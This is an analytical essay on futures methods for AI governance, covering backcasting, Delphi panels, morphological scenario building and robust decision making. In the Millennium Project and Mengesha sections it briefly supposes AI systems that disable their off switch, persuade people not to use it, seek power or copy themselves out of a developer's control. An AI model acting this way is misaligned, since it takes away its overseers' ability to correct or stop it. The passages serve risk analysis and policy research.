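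Researchers have written much more about threat models, which are accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, than about theories of victory. Convergence Analysis argues that theories of victory may be better guides to strategy because it is easier to plan for one outcome than to avoid many, and Robinson's critics of energy forecasting would have agreed. But a plan for a good outcome can fail because of a danger that nobody listed, so researchers need threat models to test it.

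Convergence Analysis suggests that a good theory of victory should be plausible, guide action, and be sustainable, meaning that the risk keeps falling instead of settling at a low level. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the annual risk starts at 1% but halves every decade, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 18%. A strategy that only holds the risk steady can still be worthwhile if it allows time for a better one.

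The table compares theories of victory with the two workshops.

| | Hungarian workshops | RAND workshop | Theories of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | AI that serves people, society and nature | Human flourishing with AI | No existential catastrophe |
| Date | 2060 | 2045 | None required |
| Who chooses the goal | 16 experts | Scenario writers, before the workshop | Researchers |
| Route | Steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025 | A story that starts in 2025 | No set procedure |
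| Loss of control | Participants assume it won't happen | Organisers set it aside | One of the main dangers to avoid |

Theories of victory lack the workshops' date, sequence of steps and participants from outside the field, but they keep the focus on the danger, which the workshops did not. The two approaches would be easy to combine, as a simple example shows.

Suppose the theory is that by 2045 no company can release a powerful AI system without a government inspector's approval. Inspectors would need legal access to data centres in every country that could build such a system, say by 2040. Those countries would have to sign a treaty by about 2035. Before signing, each would want proof that inspectors could catch cheating and recognise a dangerous system. Working backwards therefore gives researchers a deadline of about 2030 to develop reliable methods for both.

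The group can then check its deadlines against forecasts. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that AGI, if it ever arrives, will arrive by 2039, before the inspectors in this plan have access. The group would need to move faster or find a way to slow AI development. Forecasters would also point out that the whole plan is less likely to succeed than any one step. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the plan would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

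### Following visions for ten years

An attractive vision is of little use if participants go back to their old work afterwards. Most studies of participatory backcasting have examined what participants learned, either shortly after the exercise or at most three years later. For the 2007 study, Quist studied three Dutch exercises from the 1990s, five to ten years after they ended. He interviewed participants and experts and looked for research, products, policies and networks that had come out of each exercise.

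The first exercise was about alternatives to meat. According to lecture slides from TU Delft (2007), its vision was to replace 40% of meat with new protein foods by 2040, and 30 researchers from nine institutes took part. The second was about how households could eat more sustainably, and the third was about combining farming with nature, recreation and water management on the same land.

The household exercise led to almost nothing, while the other two led to substantial activity in research, business, government and public interest groups. In the meat exercise, companies invested their own money in developing and launching products, though most of the funding for both exercises still came from the government. Even after as much as ten years, the new activities were small niches within food and farming systems that otherwise carried on as before. Quist and the two supervisors of the thesis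 later wrote an article on the subject, subtitled "from vision to niche" (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011).

Looking for reasons, Quist found that the exercises with lasting effects had champions who kept promoting the vision, protection from senior people in the participating organisations, and participants who contributed money or working time. They also kept to a single vision, whereas the household exercise had several. Individual participants usually came to see the problem differently, but groups found it much harder to reach a shared view. Neither the Hungarian nor the Washington report describes participants committing money or staff to the next steps.

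A group that agrees on a single vision of the future with AI may be more likely to act on it, but under deep uncertainty that vision may be the wrong one. Organisations could reduce this danger by agreeing on one goal and preparing several routes to it.

The evidence has serious limits. Only one of the three exercises failed, and it differed from the others in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered. There was no comparison group, and some companies might have developed meat alternatives without the exercise. Quist had also worked on the meat and household projects, which could have biased the study in their favor, although its harsh verdict on the household exercise suggests it did not. Follow-up activity is only a partial measure of success, because an active network can pursue a bad plan.

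This is still better evidence than futurists have for causal layered analysis or the three horizons framework, because Quist checked what people did years later. Researchers could start a similar check on AI now, because the Hungarian participants chose steps for 2025, and that year has passed. They could ask the 16 participants which steps anyone took, and whether the participants did anything differently because of those two days.

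## Delphi studies on AI governance

The Delphi method keeps experts apart because, in a workshop, a confident speaker or an early majority can sway people who have better evidence. Organisers send each expert on a panel the same questionnaire, return an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and ask the experts to answer again. In 1964 one such panel predicted when machines would become intelligent, and more recent panels have rated ways for governments to regulate AI.

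### How the method works

RAND's researchers first used Delphi on military questions, such as how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to forecast the next fifty years. They set up six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of these worked for or advised RAND, and the others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

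Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, members of the science panel named inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years, and the organisers combined their suggestions into 49 items. In the second, each expert divided 100 percentage points among several periods, including "never", according to when an item was likely to become real. The organisers used these answers to work out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of having become real, then calculated the panel's median year and its quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

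In the third questionnaire, the organisers announced the items on which the panel broadly agreed. For other items, they reported the current state of opinion and asked anyone whose date fell outside the main range to explain why. In the fourth, they presented these minority reasons alongside the majority view and asked for final dates. The panel's median date for drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The interquartile range for correcting hereditary defects by altering genes narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010.

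When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the distance between the quartiles of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. This figure overstates how well the method produces agreement, because they dropped some of the questions on which opinion was most divided. They also reworded other questions between rounds, so some of the early disagreement may have been confusion about what the questions meant.

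### Thinking machines in 1964

The organisers first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers then asked instead when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995. After they explained that "understand" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, the median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

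The panel came to agree partly because it was answering a much narrower question, though Gordon and Helmer present the agreement as a success for clearer wording. A machine could do very well on an IQ test and still be harmless, but one that had become the most significant intelligence on earth would raise all the problems that worry AI safety researchers. The science panel had also considered this broader possibility and agreed that it would not happen for decades, if ever.

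The table compares some of the panels' forecasts with what happened. For the automation items dated 1974–1979, the panel's median forecast fell somewhere in that period.

| Forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links between shops and banks to check credit | 1974–1979 | Card companies built them in the 1970s |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Software did this well only from the late 2010s |
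| Office automation displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | American clerical employment kept growing |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Machines that could take such a test in plain English, diagrams included, arrived in the 2020s |
| Gene modification can correct some hereditary defects | 2000 | In 2000 doctors in Paris reported restoring the immune systems of infants with a hereditary disease |
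| World population reaches 5.1 billion | 2000 | It was about 6.1 billion |
| People have landed on Mars | By 2000 | Nobody has |

A median date is the year by which the panel thought an event had an even chance of happening, so a miss of a few years would prove little. The IQ forecast missed by much more. Gordon and Helmer found that the year by which experts were 90% confident was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for an even chance. For the IQ question, this gives a 90% date of about 2011 (1964 + 1.8 × 26), which was also too early. The experts had agreed more closely with each round even though their forecast was wrong.

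They admitted that a study like theirs could not foresee unexpected breakthroughs, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. They also answered a panellist who objected that publishing a forecast could change the outcome. For example, a disaster might have a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast might lead people to take precautions that cut the chance by 2 points. If the panel publishes a forecast of *x*, the chance becomes 0.3 − 0.2*x*. A forecast of 25% remains correct after publication, because 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. A forecaster who knew how people would react could therefore still publish an honest forecast, though in practice nobody knows this precisely.

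The study was better at identifying harms than at dating inventions. Almost everyone on the automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. In closing, Gordon and Helmer also warned about accidental war and the misuse of genetic engineering. They did not mention machines escaping human control, although panellists had raised the possibility that computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth.

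### A Policy Delphi on European AI law

Many questions about AI have no correct answer for a panel to converge on. Whether citizens should help write AI rules, for example, depends on what people value as well as what would work. Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions of this kind. Its organisers choose people likely to disagree, ask how desirable and feasible various policies are, and try to bring out the assumptions behind each position.

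In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used this version to study AI regulation in the European Union. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profits. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

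Respondents rated statements about the future from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and again from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable). These are the average ratings.

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
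| The European AI Office will become a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| Governments will severely restrict larger AI models on safety grounds in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the two columns a "desirability-probability gap". Respondents strongly favoured global governance and citizen participation but doubted that either would happen. By contrast, when the 1964 automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment, including retraining and shorter working weeks, its members generally thought the desirable ones were also the likely ones. The European experts apparently avoided the common tendency to expect what one hopes for.

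The gap is real, but the ratings do not support Ojanen and colleagues' conclusion that these policies are the "most improbable". Averages of 2.82 and 2.91 are close to the neutral point of 3, and respondents considered severe restrictions on large models even less likely. A neutral answer on a probability scale is also ambiguous, since one person might choose 3 to mean a 50% chance and another to mean "I don't know".

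Their measure of consensus has a similar weakness. They added the shares of respondents who chose two neighbouring points on the scale, and called the sum high consensus above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. On restrictions for large models, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which counts as high consensus even though half of that 82% took no position.

The clearest result concerned enforcement. In the second round, respondents rated six ways of keeping European AI law effective as the technology changes. Giving the AI Office and national authorities enough resources came first, averaging 4.44 out of 5. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, came last with 3.39. A legal definition of AI that favours no particular technology, which EU lawmakers consider important for keeping laws up to date, scored 3.61. Four-fifths of respondents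 also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

The experts had good reasons for this emphasis, including weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law. But a panel with many officials and hardly anyone from industry was likely to want well-funded regulators. Ojanen and colleagues reply that companies also benefit from legal certainty. That may be true, but companies could have a different view of how strict regulators should be.

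When asked about the next two decades, 36% of respondents expected AI's effects on society to be "transformative", the highest rating on that scale, and 18% (four people) expected its risks to be "extreme". The questionnaire did not define "extreme", so those four did not necessarily expect extinction. When respondents could choose up to three risks to democratic societies, 55% chose the concentration of power in AI companies and 23% chose the safety and security of advanced AI. The written comments were more informative, because they showed that respondents who gave similar ratings were worried about different things, some about harms in the next few years and others about long-term threats to human survival. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out this kind of disagreement.

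Ojanen and colleagues departed from normal Delphi practice. They gave the panel only general findings from the first round, asked mostly new questions in the second, and admitted people who had missed the first. They justify this as a way to collect more perspectives, which is reasonable, but nobody had a chance to reconsider an answer after reading the arguments against it. The study was in effect two related surveys, so it can't show whether experts who disagree about AI safety would move closer together, or at least understand one another better, through a full Delphi.

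### The Millennium Project on governing AGI

The futures exercises on AI described so far mostly leave out the possibility that people could lose control of it. The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, has put that possibility at the centre of its work. In a submission to the United Nations, it argued that governments should start on an AGI treaty soon, because creating and ratifying one could take ten, twenty or more years, and some experts think AGI could arrive within that time.

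The project began by collecting the views of 55 AI experts and leaders on 22 questions. According to the Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), the team interviewed about 25 of them and "documented" the other 30. Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023), in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, report that the experts could choose which questions to answer. The answers are useful as a collection of ideas, but they can't show how many experts held each view.

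The team used these ideas to write a questionnaire for a second, larger group. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes a "Real-Time Delphi", which has no separate rounds. From 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants could visit the questionnaire as often as they liked, read other people's comments and change their own answers. The definition of AGI required a system to have human-level ability and to be able to edit its own code and act autonomously.

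Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI. The most popular, rated 9 or 10 out of 10 by 70% of them, was a way for people and automatic systems to turn an AGI off when it breaks its operating rules. Fifty-seven per cent gave that rating to compliance with a future UN convention on AGI, 39% to national licences, and 29% to continuous auditing by software built into the AGI. The report also recommends that developers prove a system is safe before receiving a licence, that people supervise any system that copies itself, and that a UN agency watch for signs of superintelligence.

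AI safety researchers would recognise most of this list. But participants rated the requirements by importance, which doesn't show whether anyone knows how to meet them. For example, a system that can edit its own code might disable its off switch or persuade someone not to use it. Participants did point out that a sudden shutdown could cause damage and that an attacker could trigger one, and one participant suggested switching off parts of the system instead. The report also recommends that AGI respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, although many of Asimov's stories are about how those laws go wrong.

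Participants also judged five models of global governance. The table shows the share who thought each would be effective or very effective.

| Model | Share |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some tasks with other international bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few centres under international supervision | 42% |
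| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrower AI | 41% |

The results in this table are too close to show a winner. The participants gave 2,109 answers, including written comments, on 41 requirements and five models, so each item received at most about 46 answers on average. Even in a random sample of 46 people, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the top and bottom of the table. This sample was not random, because the Millennium Project's call for participants, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), invited everyone who studied or worked on the subject.

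The study was also smaller than later summaries suggest. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes a survey of 335 people from 65 countries. According to the original report, 338 people signed in, but only 229 answered at least one question. The others looked without answering, which the report justifies as educational.

Still, the work reached influential people. According to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask the project's leader, Jerome Glenn, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped pay for the study's first phase.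 This is a rare case of futurists working with people worried about AI catastrophe. The futurists contributed a wide network of participants, but no estimates of which proposals would reduce the risk, or by how much.

### Accuracy and scoring

Researchers have tested Delphi's accuracy mainly on questions whose answers were already known or soon would be. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat the simple average of separate people's estimates in twelve studies and lost in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi won in five studies and lost in one. If the methods were equally good, twelve or more wins out of fourteen would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and five or more out of six about 11% of the time. The evidence that Delphi improves on a simple average is therefore fairly strong, unless researchers left many unfavourable results unpublished,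 but the evidence that it beats an ordinary meeting is weaker.

A later experiment by Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong (2011) found less difference between methods. They had 227 people answer ten factual questions in face-to-face meetings, Delphi groups, prediction markets or nominal groups, in which people write down their ideas before discussing them. Overall, no method was significantly more accurate than the others. Rowe and Wright warned in 1999 that laboratory studies often used students and simplified versions of Delphi, which makes their results hard to apply to expert panels. None of this research tests forecasts about AI decades ahead.

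Delphi should improve accuracy when panelists who know less change their answers more than panelists who know more. This is more likely if panelists see the reasons for an answer as well as the numbers. But on a question nobody understands well, the panel may drift towards its median, as the 1964 panel seems to have done on IQ tests. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that even anonymous feedback puts some social pressure on panelists.

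A scored forecasting panel can use much of the Delphi procedure, as the 2022 tournament did. The main difference is that its organisers ask only questions whose answers people can later check. The experts in 1964 gave probabilities for each period, so Gordon and Helmer could have planned to score them, but many of the items were too vague to score. For example, nobody can say in what year "sophisticated teaching machines" came into widespread use.

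Ratings from 1 to 5 are even harder to score. Ojanen and colleagues say that later events have borne out several of their findings, including the lack of firm restrictions on large AI models. But 41% of respondents gave the neutral answer on that question, and nobody can tell whether they were right.

Organisers could make a Policy Delphi partly scoreable without losing its questions about values. They could ask for the probability that the European Commission will fine at least one AI developer under the AI Act before 2030, instead of asking whether the AI Office will become "powerful". Respondents would still rate how desirable such a fine would be. They could also give a second probability, assuming the AI Office had twice as many staff. If the two probabilities were 30% and 50%, a government would know that the panel expected extra staff to make a substantial difference, which a rating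 of 4.44 for "sufficient resources" does not show.

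## Scenarios built by combining variables

A Delphi panel answers questions one at a time, but the danger from AI depends on how the answers combine. Very capable AI might be manageable if one careful organisation controls it and disastrous if rival armies do. General morphological analysis lists such combinations and discards the impossible ones. American intelligence researchers and a European think tank have both used it to build scenarios about AI. A related method, robust decision making, tests policies against large numbers of scenarios.

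### Ruling out pairs

A group begins by listing a problem's most important variables and a few possible values for each. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) calls a choice of one value for every variable a configuration, which can serve as the outline of a scenario. The group then checks whether each pair of values could exist together and discards every configuration that contains an impossible pair.

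Here is a small invented example about AI.

| Variable | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | By 2030 | 2031–2045 | After 2045 |
| Who can build it | One organisation | A few rivals | Almost anyone |
| Rules for developers | Voluntary promises | National laws | Treaty with inspections |

Three variables with three values each give 27 configurations. Suppose the group decides that AGI cannot arrive by 2030 in a world with an inspection treaty, because governments need longer than that to negotiate one. This rules out three configurations, one for each answer about who can build AGI, and leaves 24. The group may also decide that governments would not keep relying on voluntary promises until after 2045. That rules out three more and leaves 21.

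If the group then decides that inspectors could not cope with almost anyone being able to build AGI, it removes only two more configurations, because one of the three with that pair of values is already gone. Nineteen remain. The group can now fix one value and see which values of the other variables are compatible with it. A treaty, for example, appears in only four of the nineteen, all with AGI after 2030 and either one developer or a few rivals.

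Comparing pairs of values saves a lot of work on larger problems. Seven variables with six values each produce 279,936 configurations but only 756 pairs to check (21 pairs of variables × 36 combinations of values). Ritchey reports that this check typically removes 90% or even 99% of the configurations. He also finds it useful because people who compare the values pair by pair soon notice which of their terms are vague.

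Ritchey allows three reasons for excluding a pair: it contradicts itself, it is very implausible in practice, or it conflicts with the group's values, in which case the group should say so openly. All three exclusions in the example rest on practical implausibility, so they are forecasts. Ruling out a treaty by 2030 means giving it a probability near zero, which may be wrong, since a frightening accident could make governments agree in months. That one mistake would remove every scenario in which they respond to the accident with a treaty. Ritchey advises people to stay open to combinations that seem strange at first, which is useful when looking for unfamiliar harms.

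### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used a version of the method on a much larger scale in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains staff of the US intelligence agencies. They chose 14 variables covering how AI develops, how countries and companies compete, and how people try to control AI. They report 47 values for these variables but list and multiply only 46. Four variables have four values and ten have three, which makes 15,116,544 combinations (4⁴ × 3¹⁰).

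They then surveyed people at universities, AI companies, existential risk organisations and defence and intelligence bodies, and also recruited through online forums on AI safety. One questionnaire asked how likely each value was, and another asked how it would affect society and security. The researchers received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. Respondents rated their own expertise, and those with only basic knowledge gave much more scattered answers than the others.

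These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Value | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or less | 88 | 45 |
| Countries enter an AI arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI systems that seek power are the main technical danger | 84 | 65 |
| Advanced AI arrives in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| One laboratory or government programme controls advanced AI | 75 | 38 |
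| Failures of AI systems are the dominant risk | 68 | 74 |
| Strong international governance exists | 15 | 43 |

Respondents seem to have understood "impact" as harm, since strong international governance would have a large effect on society but scored only 15 for impact. Most useful to an analyst, arms races and power-seeking AI scored high on both scales. Fast takeoff, the sudden jump to superintelligence in the first row, scored highest on impact but below 50 on likelihood. Kilian and colleagues take its likelihood score and the low score for control by a single organisation as signs that researchers were finding flaws in the older argument that one system would suddenly overtake everyone. They had no earlier survey with the same questions, so they can't show that opinion had changed.

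The likelihood scores are not probabilities. Respondents gave 42% to advanced AI in under 20 years, 66% to 20–40 years and 43% to more than 40 years. These periods are mutually exclusive except for a small overlap in their definitions, but the scores add up to 151%. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each value separately and described the task as ranking rather than prediction, yet they report the results as percentages.

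They also averaged the scores of each pair of values. AGI scored 51 for likelihood and a competitive race to build it scored 55, so the pair scored 53. But a pair cannot be more likely than the less likely of its two values. If the scores were probabilities and the two values were independent, the chance of both would be about 28% (0.51 × 0.55).

The researchers then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups using k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar scores. They assigned each value to one of the groups and wrote a scenario for each group.

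| Scenario | What happens | Advanced AI arrives | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, AI stays weak, and cyberattacks are the main danger | After about 2062 | Low to moderate impact, low to moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | Powerful companies in several countries compete, and institutions can't keep up | 2042–2062 | One of the more plausible |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI systems interact and become hard to control | 2042–2062 | Low impact, moderate or higher likelihood |
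| Emergence | During an arms race, AI in an Asian country suddenly becomes superintelligent | Before 2042 | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

The scenarios are vivid and cover several kinds of danger, including loss of control. But the procedure grouped values with similar scores, and such values don't necessarily fit together. The consistency check seems to have removed almost nothing. The 46 values, plus three about superintelligence in the survey's appendix, form 1,119 pairs across different variables, and the researchers kept almost exactly that many.

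This may explain some odd combinations. Accelerating Change combines fierce competition with fairly good safety standards, and Kilian and colleagues call parts of it unintuitive. Emergence is set in Asia, although respondents thought the United States or Europe much more likely than Asia to develop advanced AI first (78 against 54). They gave Asia a higher impact score (66 against 20), which is probably why the algorithm grouped it with fast takeoff. An intelligence analyst who took the scenario literally might watch the wrong countries.

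### Nine yes-or-no questions

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published scenarios about advanced AI and described how its staff had made them. They listed 25 variables that could change important decisions and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They dropped job losses, for instance, because these depend mostly on how autonomous AI systems become. They then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question.

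Most of the questions are precise. One is whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of the whole AI research process. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. A third is whether anyone knows a method that reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. This precision makes it easier to check whether a scenario is coming true.

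Nine yes-or-no questions produce 512 combinations. The centre's staff excluded four kinds:

- AI cannot automate AI research, and nobody knows how to align very advanced systems. They thought alignment would matter less in such a world.
- One developer is far ahead, the American lead over China is narrow, and no international agreement exists.
- Powerful AI models are free to download, and nobody misuses them on a large scale.
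- The United States and China are in an arms race, and AI cannot automate AI research.

Together these rules leave 210 combinations. The second rule excludes a combination of three values, any two of which could coexist, so checking only pairs would have missed it. The staff say that harmless open models are quite possible, but the third rule leaves them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is reasonable for a warning exercise, but a reader who sees only the finished scenarios could conclude that open models always lead to disaster.

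The first and fourth rules are more doubtful. An AI system that is bad at AI research could still cause serious harm while pursuing the wrong goal. Governments could start an arms race because they expect AI to automate research, before it does.

The staff then used their judgement to reduce the remaining combinations to ten storylines, about as many as they thought readers could take in. The published scenarios belong to five families, including a plateau in progress, an arms race and a rapid takeoff. Some, such as "Licensed Utopia", end well. In "Loss of Control", AI systems try to consolidate power.

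A group of 20 experts from universities, civil society and government reviewed the drafts. The centre invited nobody directly affiliated with industry, to avoid commercial influence. The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought that rival powers might settle into a long standoff, so the arms race scenario now has two endings. But many of the reviewers worked for organisations that study AI risk or forecasting, and they may have shared assumptions that outsiders would have challenged.

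Publishing the method also lets readers find mistakes. The staff define a narrow American lead as less than a year, but describe it as at least a year when explaining the second rule. They define a powerful open model as one trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations, although they acknowledge that a model's abilities also depend on how efficiently its developer trains it. A developer with better training methods could therefore give away a very capable model that falls below that threshold, and the answer to the centre's question would still be no.

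The staff decided not to assign likelihoods to the scenarios, because they wanted policymakers to think through every possibility. This avoids the kind of false precision found in the Kilian study, but it also means that a minister with a limited budget can't tell whether to spend more on preparing for "Licensed Utopia" or "Loss of Control".

### The case for scenarios over forecasts

Corin Katzke argued for this kind of work in a 2024 article for Convergence Analysis, on the grounds that AI policymakers cannot rely on forecasts. Some of his reasons, such as expert disagreement and the lack of a reference class, also came up in the debate over the 2022 existential risk tournament. He added that the combined Metaculus forecast only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, although another analysis of different questions found better results.

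Katzke concludes that policy researchers should evaluate each strategy across several plausible futures instead of planning for one. They can judge a strategy by whether it would prevent known routes to catastrophe or help achieve a theory of victory. He sees scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, partly because it helps identify which questions forecasters should answer.

Katzke also explains why variables should be combined. Someone who prefers AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard, may still want AGI in five years if alignment is easy, because the benefits would come sooner. He points to Hua and Belfield's study of how well European competition law would work under different AI developments. Their variables had 486 possible combinations, too many to examine by hand, so with one exception they examined the variables separately and could not see effects like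 this one.

The later scoring of the 2022 tournament supports Katzke's doubts about forecasts, but the people who build scenarios have no better source of knowledge than forecasters do. Katzke himself thinks the Kilian study's scenarios can predict only as well as the expert judgements behind them. The same applies to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, because its staff and reviewers had to judge which futures were plausible. Building scenarios helps people consider more possibilities, but it does not correct their mistaken beliefs about AI.

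### Testing a policy against many futures

In robust decision making, analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the method for problems of deep uncertainty. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that experts who base their advice on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust and make good decisions harder.

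The process starts with the XLRM matrix, the worksheet that the Horizon Summit borrowed. Analysts turn the relationships listed on it into a computer model and run each policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures. A statistical algorithm then searches the results for the conditions under which a policy tends to fail. People use this information to improve the policy, often by adding signposts (events that would trigger a change of plan), and then test it again.

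An early RAND study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. The researchers built a model with thirty uncertain inputs and chose 1,611 futures that were consistent with economic theory and the previous fifty years of data. Taxes alone worked best when climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise the combination worked best, and it was only slightly worse where taxes alone were better. The researchers then used a computer to search for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none.

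Analysts often compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result any available policy could achieve in the same future. The scores below are invented, and 10 is the best possible result.

| Policy | Slow AI progress | Fast progress, AI easy to control | Fast progress, AI hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Strict licensing now | 4 | 5 | 8 |
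| Inspections now, licensing after a warning sign | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Voluntary standards have a regret of 0 in the first two futures but 8 in the third. Strict licensing has a regret of 6 if AI progresses slowly. The adaptive policy in the last row is never the best, but its regret is never more than 2, so we can identify it as the robust choice without estimating how likely each future is.

The next step is to look for a future in which this policy would fail, such as one where AI is hard to control and no warning sign appears in time. Suppose the adaptive policy and voluntary standards would both score 0 there, while strict licensing would still score 8. The adaptive policy's worst-case regret is then 8, compared with 6 for strict licensing. The test shows that the adaptive policy depends on a warning sign appearing in time, which is useful to know even before anyone decides between the two.

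### Uses in AI policy

No published study yet appears to have run a full analysis of this kind on AI policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls for a shared computer model that think tanks could use to test their plans against tens of thousands of futures, including different versions of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The author identifies two risks. Think tanks using the same model could all make the same mistakes, and warning signs may come too late when companies and governments keep their progress secret. The adaptive policy in the example fails for the second reason.

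Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends using robust decision making to improve AI companies' safety policies. These policies mostly describe how a company will prevent an accident, and include little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha gives the example of an AI model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

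Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. This is a good use of scenarios under deep uncertainty, because people who disagree about the probability of an accident can still tell one another how they would respond to it. But he has not simulated any part of the proposal, and companies may prefer to keep their plans vague.

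Two other publications have similar aims. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes using generative AI to rewrite and evaluate large numbers of scenarios. This takes much less work than building a model by hand, but the results depend on the AI system's assumptions about the effects of policies. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

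Sarma and colleagues recommend signposts for governments. For example, they suggest that officials should reconsider any plan based on slow progress once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once AI has largely automated more than half of AI research. The second signpost needs a more exact definition. If a company reported that its AI agents could complete half of the short research tasks its staff gave them, officials still wouldn't know what share of all AI research the agents could do.

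The main obstacle to a full analysis is building the model. The climate researchers could discard futures that did not fit fifty years of economic data. Nobody has comparable data on how licensing affects the chance of losing control of AI, so analysts would have to invent many of the relationships, as in the table above. They could still learn which assumptions change the ranking of policies, but they might overlook a failure that their model cannot produce.

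### Choosing between policies that can fail

Katzke notes that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario but that most strategies will work only in some. In the example, strict licensing is a poor choice if AI progresses slowly, and the adaptive policy is a disaster if no warning comes. People then have to judge which scenarios are more likely, although scenario planning was supposed to make such judgements less important.

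Choosing the policy that succeeds in the most futures amounts to giving each future the same probability, even if the analyst never states one. If a score of 5 or more counts as a success, both policies succeed in three of the four futures. But an analyst could split slow progress into two futures, one in which investors lose interest and one in which engineers hit a technical barrier. The adaptive policy would then succeed in four of five futures and strict licensing in three of five, although nothing about the world had changed.

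In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss this challenge to "robust satisficing", the rule of choosing a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures. They ask whether the rule seems sensible only because people are relying on probabilities without saying so, and why anyone should settle for a good-enough policy when they could look for the best one and count robustness among its merits.

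Another way is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. This helps little with existential risk, because under any policy someone can imagine a future in which humanity dies out, so all the worst cases are equally bad.

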